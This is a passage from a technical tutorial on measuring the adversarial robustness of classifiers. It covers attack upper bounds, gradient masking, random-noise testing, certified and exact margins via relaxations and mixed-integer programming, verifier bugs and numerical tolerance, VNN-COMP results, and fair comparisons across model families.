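Every result is a valid upper bound, so an experimenter can run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each point. Scionis and colleagues chose combinations of minimum-norm attacks, with restarts, for a fixed limit on passes through the network. They compared these with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 robustly trained image networks. They scored each method by how close it came to the shortest distances found by any attack in their pool. With a limit of 12,000 passes, their combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in the 1-norm, 12 in the 2-norm and 10 in the ∞-norm. Only an exact method can show how far those shortest distances are from the true margins. On the small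 MNIST network of Carlini and colleagues, the attack overshot the true margin by about 12% on average in the ∞-norm.

### When the gradient hides the errors

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give no useful direction towards nearby misclassified inputs. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the network looks more robust than it is.

The two-neuron network has this problem at the origin. Both neurons receive an input of exactly 0, where ReLU has a corner and no unique slope. If the software sets the slope there to 0, the gradient is zero. Then a single gradient step doesn't move the input, neither does PGD started from the data point, and DeepFool divides by zero, even though the boundary is only 0.5 away, at (0.5, 0). If the slope were set to 1 instead, a single linearised step would find that point exactly.

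Large logits can have the same effect. Multiplying f by 200 doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the score at (0, 0.1) to 180. The gradient of the logistic loss then contains the factor 1/(1 + e¹⁸⁰), which is about 10⁻⁷⁸. A standard 32-bit float can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is zero. The Carlini–Wagner objective avoids this failure because it uses the logits directly.

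Masking also occurs in trained models. Yadav and colleagues tested random-feature classifiers, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the last layer learns. When they drew the first-layer weights to imitate a Laplacian kernel, some were extremely large. These classifiers looked robust under gradient attacks, and one version kept its accuracy even at very large ε, but a search without gradients found many more errors. The same comparison showed no masking in classifiers that imitated a Gaussian kernel, where such large weights are rare.

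The search used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the slope of the loss along a random direction from the loss at two inputs on opposite sides of the current one. Because the two inputs are a finite distance apart, the estimate can capture a broad trend where the exact gradient reflects only a narrow local fluctuation.

Four checks help to expose masking or a weak attack:

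- **More steps.** If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps grows, the search had not finished.
- **Restarts.** If random starts find errors that the first run missed, one run isn't enough.
- **A search without gradients.** If it finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are misleading.
- **A very large ε.** The ball then contains inputs that the network assigns to other classes, so an attack that still fails is broken.

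No single check is sufficient. At the origin, running PGD for more steps doesn't change the result, but using a very large ε reveals the failure. At (0, 0.1), PGD passes the large-ε check because it finds an error at ε = 1, but it still overestimates the distance by 27% until restarts find the shorter route.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum attention models, requires such checks before any claim of robustness. For results at ε = 0.15, an attack with ε = 3 must succeed, SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD, PGD must beat a random change, and the highest loss found must not fall as ε grows. The last condition holds automatically if the experimenter carries over errors found at a small ε to larger ones, since they are still inside the ball. When errors were not carried over, the loss failed to rise steadily with ε in 5 of 40 sets of PGD runs. All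 the required checks passed, but the study applied them to only one example for each combination of model and random seed.

### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a sequence of inputs, and some researchers look for signs of robustness in that sequence. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested three such signs on Fashion-MNIST. He trained the same small convolutional network in three ways: on ordinary images, and with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 0.2 in the ∞-norm. He measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD, a step size of ε/4, and three random restarts.

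| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

He then recorded a single PGD run with ε = 0.1 for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss rose in nearly the same way for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

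The second sign was the cosine between successive gradients, which is 1 when the direction stays the same. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, so the more robust network had the less stable gradients. Durgule found that the third sign, the step at which the label first changed, separated the networks most clearly, and concluded that neither a smooth loss curve nor steady gradients measure robustness.

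The result for the gradients supports this conclusion better than the result for the loss. Durgule contrasts the similar loss curves with the gap of 60 percentage points in robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2 points, so we would expect similar curves there. The step of first failure can't separate the two networks by much at ε = 0.1 either, since at least 85% of the correctly classified images survive the attack in one and 89% in the other.

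The number of steps PGD takes to find an error doesn't measure the distance to it either. With steps of ε/4, PGD can cross the whole ball in eight steps, and the other twelve mostly move along its edge. An image that fails at step 15 may be no farther from an error than an image that fails at step 5.

### Why random noise is no substitute

Adding random noise to a data point and checking the label needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. But in high dimensions, random noise almost always misses nearby errors, as the earlier example with 100 inputs showed.

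Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from a data point with d inputs. A random change moves the point towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/√d of the change's length, so the change has to be about r√d long to reach the boundary. With 500 inputs, that is about 22 times r, the worst-case distance.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relationship for linear classifiers and for nearly flat boundaries. They also considered an attacker who can search for the best change, but only within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one possible in the full space. If m is 1% of d, the change is only about 10 times as long.

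For noise in 500 dimensions, the theorem requires the boundary to be so flat that its radius of curvature is at least 2,500 times its distance from the data point. The best boundary for the concentric spheres has radius 1.15 and is 0.15 from the data, a ratio of less than 8, so the theorem doesn't apply. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the data point, so by Pythagoras' theorem it moves the point outwards. A point on the inner sphere crosses the boundary once the noise is about 0.57 long, which is only 3.8 times the margin. A point on the outer sphere moves away from the boundary, so noise of any length almost never causes an error there.

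Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how often noise succeeds. They sample uniformly from a ball of radius δ around a data point at distance ε from a flat boundary. With n inputs, the probability of landing on the other side is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For 500 inputs and noise up to twice the worst-case distance, the probability is below 3 × 10⁻³². At ten times the distance, it is at most 4%.

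They also tested trained networks, using small convolutional networks they trained to separate pairs of classes for three of the datasets and existing networks for ImageNet. Their attack followed the gradient at each image and tried 256 step lengths to find the shortest that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image where the attack had succeeded, scaling them to a multiple of the attack's length. The table gives results on test images, as medians over pairs of classes for those three datasets.

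| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Noise succeeds at 2 times the length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | near 0 |
| Noise succeeds at 5 times the length | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | near 0 |
| Noise succeeds at 10 times the length | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

Noise counts as successful here if at least one of the 2,000 changes alters the label. The low ImageNet figure fits the theory, since those images have 150,528 input values, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images.

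The CIFAR-10 figure at ten times the length is much higher than the formula allows. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the true margin, 2,000 samples would include an error for at most about 1 image in 5,000. Curved boundaries could explain the difference. The attack may also have overestimated the margin, because it searched in only one direction. If the true margins were about 60% of the lengths it found, even flat boundaries would produce roughly the observed rate.

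Sutton and colleagues also show that random noise is more likely to change a label when the classes have no gap between them. They consider two half-balls whose flat faces are parallel, with the boundary halfway between the faces. If there is a gap, the chance that noise changes a label falls exponentially as the dimension grows, but if the faces touch, it stays above a fixed positive value. This is because in high dimensions most points in a half-ball lie very close to its flat face, so when the faces touch, even the small part of the noise that points across the boundary is enough to change the label. Random testing can therefore miss a classifier's weakness when the margin is positive.

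Adding noise during training didn't remove the errors either. For aeroplanes against cars in CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues added noise of up to 1 to every input value, in images whose values run from 0 to 1. Test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 84.0%, and the attack still succeeded on 74.4% of the correctly classified images, compared with 86.9% without the noise.

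## Proving lower bounds and computing the exact radius

When an attack finds no error within distance ε of an input, only a proof that covers every point in that ball can show that there is none. The radius of a ball proven to contain no errors is a certified radius, a lower bound on the input margin. Most proofs give a radius smaller than the true margin because they replace the network with an approximation that is easier to bound. An exact method analyzes the network itself and covers every case, so it gives the margin, or exact radius, but it takes far more computing time.

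We can measure how much each simplification loses on the same two-neuron network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), again at the point (0, 0.1), where f is 0.9. To certify a radius ε, we must show that f stays above 0 throughout the ball. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two neurons.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, one layer at a time. They treat the previous layer's values as if each could vary independently.

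For ε = 0.3 in the ∞-norm, x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.4. So z₁ is at most 0.7 and z₂ is at most 0.5, which means f is at least 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.2. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't certify the radius, even though the lowest value of f in the ball is 0.3. The bound is too low because no single input maximizes both z₁ and z₂. The first reaches 0.7 only when x₂ is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.5 only when x₂ is −0.2.

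For any ε above 0.05, the same steps give f ≥ 1 − 4ε. Interval bounds therefore certify a radius of 0.25, while the true margin is 0.45. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network, but in deeper networks the slack in each layer's bounds carries over into the next layer's bounds.

### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose interval bounds show that the value z entering a neuron lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron simply outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Such a neuron is stable. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and we can enclose its output between two lines. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use parallel ones:

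u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. After these replacements, the bound on the network's output is linear in the input, and the dual norm gives its minimum over the ball.

With ε = 0.3 again, z₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.7, and z₂ between −0.7 and 0.5. Both output weights are negative, so we bound f from below with the upper lines, 0.583(z₁ + 0.5) and 0.417(z₂ + 0.7). Subtracting them from 1 gives f ≥ 0.417 − x₁ − 0.167x₂. The minimum of this bound over the ball is 0.05, at (0.3, 0.4). Because it is positive, the relaxation certifies radius 0.3, where interval bounds failed. The largest radius it certifies is 0.317.

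On small digit classifiers, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were between a third and a half of the exact radii, and their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver they compared it with. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true margin in the 1-norm, where n is the number of neurons.

### Lipschitz products

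The third method divides the score by a Lipschitz constant, computed as the product of the layers' constants. In the 2-norm, each of the two layers here has a constant of √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45. No smaller constant is valid, because the slope of f is 2 wherever both neurons are on. The certified radius is 0.05 below the exact radius because f falls more slowly near the data point, where the second neuron is still off.

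In the ∞-norm, each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only 0.225. The smallest valid constant is still 2, which would certify 0.45, the exact margin. In deeper networks, Weng and colleagues found that products of layer constants certify radii close to zero. They certified larger radii by bounding only the slopes that occur inside the ball.

| Method | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
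|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.412 | 0.317 |
| Lipschitz product | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| **Exact radius** | **0.5** | **0.45** |
| Linearised attack | 0.636 | 0.45 |

The Lipschitz product is the best of the three lower bounds in the 2-norm and the worst in the ∞-norm. All three are valid, so an experimenter can compute several and keep the largest.

### Exact search

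With two neurons that can each be on or off, this network has four cases, and we can find the nearest error in each.

| First neuron | Second neuron | f | Nearest error, 2-norm | Nearest error, ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 | None | None |
| On | Off | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.636 | **0.45** |
| Off | On | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.781 | 0.6 |
| On | On | 1 − 2x₁ | **0.5** | 0.5 |

The smallest entry in each column is the exact radius. The linearised attack covered only the second case, which contains the data point.

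Listing the cases is hopeless for larger networks, since n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ of them. Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints then tie the neuron's output y to the value z that enters it:

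- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. In both cases y is ReLU(z). The solver minimises the distance from the data point, subject to these constraints and to the condition that another class has at least as high a logit as the correct one. For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, the problem is linear apart from the binary variables. For the 2-norm, the distance makes it quadratic.

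The solver uses branch and bound to avoid checking most of the cases. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which replaces each unstable ReLU with a linear relaxation. If the relaxed problem contains no error, the original problem contains none either. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately.

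For example, at ε = 0.4 in the ∞-norm, the linear relaxation gives only f ≥ −0.25, so we split on the second neuron. If it is off, z₁ is at most 0.9 and f is at least 0.1, so we don't need to split on the first neuron. If it is on, we do. With both neurons on, f = 1 − 2x₁ is at least 0.2, and with only the second on, f is at least 0.3. Since f is positive in every branch, the network is robust at ε = 0.4.

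Some verifiers can only decide whether an error exists within a given ε, but we can use bisection with them to find the distance to the nearest error. In the 2-norm, we can start with the certified radius of 0.45 as the lower bound and the attack's distance of 0.636 as the upper bound. At the midpoint, 0.543, the verifier finds an error, so the margin is smaller. At the next midpoint, 0.497, it proves there is none. Eight such steps locate the margin to within 0.001.

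Bisection can find the exact radius only with a complete verifier, one that gives a definite answer for every input if it has enough time. Interval bounds and linear relaxations are incomplete on their own, so the network may still be robust at a radius they fail to certify. Bisection with an incomplete method therefore gives only a certified lower bound on the exact radius.

### The first exact check of an attack and a defence

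Carlini and colleagues used bisection to find the true nearest errors for their 2017 comparison. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons and 97% accuracy. For each of 10 test images, they looked for the nearest input that the network assigns to each of the 9 wrong digits, 90 searches in all. They started each search from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack and bisected with Reluplex, an early complete verifier, until the upper and lower bounds on the distance were within 0.001 of each other.

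In the ∞-norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. The attack's average distance on these was 0.042, and the true average was 0.038. The attack's distances were about 12% too large on average, but in many cases the true nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found.

They then repeated the searches on an adversarially trained copy of the network. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average distance to the nearest error rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a 4.2-fold gain. Because these distances are exact to within 0.001, no future attack can overturn the gain on those images. If the distances had come from an attack alone, gradient masking could have explained the gain. In 7 of the 35 searches, however, adversarial training brought the nearest error closer, by an average of 13%.

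The 35 searches aren't representative. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the searches that finished but 0.063 for all 90, so the searches Reluplex finished were mostly ones where errors were close. The gain is about 3.5-fold when measured by the attack's distances on all 90 searches. The distances are also larger on average than the input margins, because an image's input margin is the smallest of its nine distances.

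### Exact results for larger networks

Tjeng and colleagues made exact search practical for much larger networks. On small digit classifiers, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also showed that the best certified radii of the time averaged less than half the true distance in the ∞-norm.

Most of the speed came from tight bounds l and u. The method computes interval bounds first, then runs a slower linear program only for neurons that might still be unstable. One convolutional network had 4,804 neurons, but on average only 121 were unstable within 0.1 of a test image, and the others needed no binary variable. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric bound raised the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

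The next table gives the share of MNIST test images that have a misclassified point within ∞-norm distance ε. Two of the training methods use certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the worst loss in the ball around each training image.

| Network and training | ε | PGD finds an error | Exact search finds an error | Exact search doesn't prove robust | Earlier methods don't prove robust |
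|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | – |
| 500 hidden neurons, certified training | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 34.77% |

The verifier settled every image in the first two rows, so the middle columns agree there. The robust accuracy of the first network at ε = 0.1 is therefore exactly 95.62%. In the second row, PGD missed an error on about a fifth of the vulnerable images. It was most likely to fail when the nearest error was only slightly closer than ε. In the last two rows, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on some images, so the middle columns differ.

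### Checking the verifiers

A bug in a verifier can make its proofs wrong. Anyone can check a misclassified input that the verifier reports by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check when the verifier reports that none exists, and the true answer for a trained network is usually unknown.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriStress-GT, a framework with nine ways to generate a network together with a data point and a radius at which the network is robust. The robustness follows from how the network is constructed.

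One design uses pairs of neurons whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, say 0.2. At least one neuron in each pair then outputs 0.1 or more. For example, if one neuron's input falls to −0.9, the other's rises to 1.1. The correct class's logit is the minimum, over all pairs, of the larger output in each pair. All other logits are 0, so no input can change the label. Interval bounds fail to prove this because they are computed for each neuron separately, and so include the impossible case where both neurons in a pair are off.

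Another design uses mixed-integer programming to compute the exact radius of an ordinary ReLU network, then sets ε slightly below it. The labels are less certain for 22 networks with polynomial activations. For these, the researchers ran 50 numerical searches for a decision boundary inside the ball and kept the cases in which all 50 failed, which is strong evidence but not proof that the ball contains no boundary.

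Five verifiers ran on 225 of these problems, with a limit of 10 minutes each. The correct answer was always "robust". α,β-CROWN returned it 193 times, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105, although some of the lower totals reflect network types that a tool can't process. When ε was 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers wrongly reported an error.

Troxell and colleagues also set ε above the exact radius, so that an error existed, and found a bug in a widely used verifier that they don't name. With ten classes, an error exists if any of the nine wrong classes can outscore the correct one. One step of the verifier checked the wrong classes in turn but kept only the last result. If the third could outscore the correct class but the ninth could not, the verifier reported the network as robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

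An experimenter can test a verifier in the same way before relying on it. On the two-neuron network in the ∞-norm, the verifier should report "robust" at ε = 0.44 and find an error at ε = 0.46.

### Numerical tolerance

Troxell and colleagues trace many of the false verdicts at 0.999 of the exact radius to numerical tolerance. Because computers round their results, solvers accept a constraint as satisfied if it fails by less than a small tolerance. In the two-neuron network, the lowest value of f in the ∞-norm ball is 0.9 − 2ε, which is 0.0009 at 0.999 of the exact radius. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.001 would treat this as zero and report an error that doesn't exist.

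A given tolerance on f shifts the measured radius more when the logits are smaller. A tolerance of 0.0001 shifts the radius by only 0.00005. If we multiply the last layer by 0.001, the decision boundary stays where it is, but the same tolerance shifts the radius by 0.05, from 0.45 to 0.4. Networks with small logits therefore need a smaller tolerance, unless the experimenter scales up the last layer first.

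The yearly competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, had this problem in 2025. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an error that a tool had found on one machine could disappear on another. They scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more errors were accepted as genuine, and these contradicted some verdicts of "robust". Two tools swapped places in the ranking, and the number of problems credited to a third fell from 1,439 to 1,057.

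The 2026 competition changed the rule, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An input reported as a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the ball, and the organisers rerun the network on it with fixed software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against another tool that proved robustness. The same rule suits toy experiments. An error that exists only within the tolerance should not lower the measured margin, and a difference between two models is not meaningful if it is smaller than the effect of the tolerance.

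### What the tools can do now

The leading tools have converged on combining linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It tightens its linear bounds by adjusting their slopes with gradient steps, and it incorporates the on/off decisions from branch and bound into them. It can also use mixed-integer programming for small networks.

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems from areas including aircraft collision avoidance, image classification and control systems. Many had a time limit of a few minutes or less.

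| Tool | Solved in 2026 | Incorrect or missing a valid error |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck, which came second, is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation without branching. It still solved 46% of the problems, so an experimenter with a small network may not need anything more elaborate for most data points.

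These totals include both problems where a tool must find an error and problems where it must complete a proof. For most of them, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, and a tool loses points for a false "robust" verdict only if another tool finds the error. Some benchmarks avoid this limitation. One consists of networks that encode 100 logic formulas, half of them constructed to have a solution, and another contains errors placed where PGD is unlikely to find them. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs of robustness that others can check.

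### When the verifier runs out of time

If a complete verifier stops early, the experimenter should record the largest radius that bisection has proved, the smallest distance at which it has found an error, and the time limit. If the two-neuron search had stopped after two steps, the correct record would be "between 0.497 and 0.543".

When a search didn't finish, Carlini and colleagues recorded its last upper bound as if it were the exact distance. This made the attack look better than it was. On the ordinary network in the ∞-norm, the attack's distance exceeded the recorded one by an average of 11.6% for the finished searches but 6.0% for all 90. Dropping the unfinished searches isn't a good solution either, because the finished ones may be unrepresentative, as they were in that experiment.

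For a fixed ε, each test point is proved robust, found to have an error, or left unresolved. Robust accuracy is at least the share proved robust and at most that share plus the unresolved share. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks for which this range matters, each tested on 10,000 images at ε = 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| | Proved robust | Unresolved | Possible robust accuracy |
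|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. If we counted timeouts as failures, we would be comparing how easy the networks are to verify as well as how robust they are.

Verification time depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons, which does not measure robustness. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with the same architecture, one trained adversarially and the other with certified training. The adversarially trained network had 546 unstable neurons per image instead of 121 and took 39 times as long to verify, although the exact search found errors for it on a slightly smaller share of images.

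Their network with 500 hidden neurons gives more direct evidence. The verifier timed out on 1,645 of the 10,000 test images, and another method had already proved 372 of these robust. The researchers then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and the share of images not proved robust fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The share with a confirmed error rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%, so the new network was mainly easier to verify rather than more robust.

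Whether a verifier times out also depends on its method. PyRAT certified all 14 of Troxell and colleagues' networks with paired neurons, but NeuralSAT certified 6. On the 31 networks with a known exact radius, NeuralSAT certified 27 and PyRAT 19. Trying a second tool on the unresolved points can therefore narrow the range.

A timeout is more likely when ε is close to the true margin. In one test, Troxell and colleagues placed five data points 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary. α,β-CROWN certified all five in about 8 seconds each when ε was 75% of that distance, but four timed out after 5 minutes when ε was 99.5% of it. When a point stays unresolved, repeating the check at a somewhat smaller ε often certifies a radius close to the original target.

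A verifier timeout isn't evidence of robustness, even if PGD has found no adversarial examples, since PGD is most likely to miss those just inside ε.

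## Comparing architectures and random seeds fairly

An input margin is a distance between two inputs. All classifiers for a task take the same inputs, so their input margins have the same units whatever the architecture. Logit margins have no common unit, because one network's logits can change much faster with the input than another's, and a nearest-neighbour classifier has no logits.

### What has to be equal

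The experimenter has to compare both models' margins under the same norm and input scaling, and convert any margin measured on rescaled inputs back to the original units.

Test accuracy also affects the comparison. A misclassified point has a margin of zero, which lowers the less accurate model's average. Excluding each model's misclassified points biases the comparison the other way, because the more accurate model's average then includes difficult points that the other model's average leaves out. It is fairer to average over the points that both models label correctly, and to report accuracy separately.

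The training method can affect robustness more than the architecture does. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who compared a small vision transformer with a convolutional network of similar capacity. When both networks had the same optimiser, data augmentation and training schedule, their robustness to attacks was indistinguishable, although earlier work had suggested that transformers were more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a second study in which transformers had no consistent advantage under standard training.

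Architecture can also matter under one training method and not another. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares two large convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, each trained with and without adversarial examples. The two networks had nearly the same distances to the boundary when trained without adversarial examples, but the WideResNet had larger distances when both were trained with them.

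The search for errors has to be equally good on both models, and running the same attack on both doesn't ensure this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, studied gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. On a web spam dataset, the average ∞-norm margin estimated by an attack was 0.027 after ordinary training and 0.048 after robust training, a 1.8-fold gain. The exact averages were 0.00076 and 0.015, a 20-fold gain. The attack overestimated the first margin about 35-fold and the second only about threefold.

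The share of points that a verifier can solve exactly depends on the architecture. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers, and all five certified all 50 of their convolutional networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. On 22 polynomial networks, the best verifier certified 16 and three certified none. Two of the five could not process attention layers. When the share of unresolved points differs between networks, the experimenter should compare the possible ranges of robust accuracy, not just the certified shares.

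### How to find the margin in each family

| Family | Best result for a small model |
|---|---|
| Linear | Exact, by formula |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact for one neighbour, bounds for more |
| Decision tree | Exact, in time proportional to the tree's size |
| Tree ensemble | Exact, but slow for many trees |
| ReLU, including convolutional | Exact, by mixed-integer programming |
| Polynomial | Exact in the 2-norm, by solving equations |
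| Built-in Lipschitz limit | Lower bound from the logits |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold | Lower bound |
| Transformer | Depends on how we measure distance |

The linear formula and the exact search for ReLU networks apply to convolutional layers without changes. A convolutional layer is a matrix multiplication in which many weights are zero or shared, so the same constraints describe it.

Measuring the distance to the boundary along a straight line towards a training point of another class can overestimate a nearest-neighbour classifier's margin. Suppose class A has a training point at (0, 0) and class B has one at (2, 0). The boundary is the line x₁ = 1, so a test point at (0.9, 3) has a margin of 0.1. If it moves straight towards the B point, it crosses the boundary only after 0.29.

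Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compute the exact margin with one quadratic program for each training point xⱼ of another class. For a test point z, they

minimise ½‖δ‖², subject to ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every training point xᵢ of the correct class

The constraints require the altered input to be at least as close to xⱼ as to any point of the correct class. The squared terms in δ cancel, so each constraint is linear in δ and the program is easy to solve. The input margin is the length of the shortest δ across all the programs. The calculation takes polynomial time, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, the programs become linear.

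An MNIST test image involves about 54,000 programs, but most can be skipped. To bring z closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ, the change has to reach the plane halfway between the two training points, so the distance to that plane is a lower bound on the program's answer. If that distance exceeds the shortest change found so far, the program can't improve the result. After sorting the training points by distance and applying this test, Wang and colleagues had to solve only 2.5 programs per image on average.

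The table gives average 2-norm distances for 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the halfway planes | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| **Exact margin** | **1.491** | **1.128** |
| Program for the closest other-class point only | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight line to a nearby other-class point | 1.851 | 1.446 |
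| Straight line to the mean of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

When the classifier takes a vote among K neighbours, the number of combinations grows too quickly for us to compute the margin exactly. For telling handwritten 0s from 8s, the average margin lies between 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, and between 2.18 and 3.79 with nine. These bounds don't show which classifier has the larger margin, although the attack's upper bounds alone would suggest that the one with nine neighbours is about 50% more robust.

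Wang and colleagues also compared the one-neighbour classifier with a small convolutional network on MNIST, at ε = 0.1 in the ∞-norm. The one-neighbour classifier had an exact robust error of 27.06%. An attack on the network produced an error of 81.68%, and the verifier could not prove any image robust, so the network's true robust error was between 81.68% and 100%. The one-neighbour classifier was therefore more robust, even though the network's exact robust error is unknown.

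On Fashion-MNIST, the robust error was 78.25% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and at least 81.85% for the network. These figures include the unaltered images that each model mislabelled, which were 23.47% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 9.36% for the network. Among the images that each model labelled correctly, 72% had an error within ε for the nearest-neighbour classifier and at least 80% for the network. The nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage doesn't extend to robustly trained networks. After certified training, the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has an exact robust error of 4.38% at the same ε.

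Each split in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the points that reach a given leaf form a box. A point's margin is its distance to the nearest box with a different label. Suppose a tree predicts B only if x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.3. The point (0.4, 0.1) has to rise by 0.1 in x₁ and 0.2 in x₂ to reach the B box, so its margin is 0.3 in the 1-norm, 0.224 in the 2-norm and 0.2 in the ∞-norm.

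In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and finding the exact margin is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues use the fact that a set of boxes shares a common region if every two of them overlap. They merge a few trees at a time into combined boxes, then bound the total output. On a boosted MNIST model, this gave an average lower bound of 0.011 in about 5 seconds per image. Mixed-integer programming also gave an average of 0.011, but it took 367 seconds per image and was run on only 50 images instead of 500. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) instead restricts the ensemble to a form that can be verified in nearly linear time.

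In a polynomial network, the activation raises its input to a fixed power d, without first setting negative inputs to zero as the polynomial ReLU does. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses the fact that the shortest line from a data point to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. This condition and the equation of the boundary form a system of polynomial equations. The solver starts from an easier system with known solutions and tracks them all as it gradually changes that system into the required one. The distance from the data point to the nearest real solution is the exact 2-norm margin.

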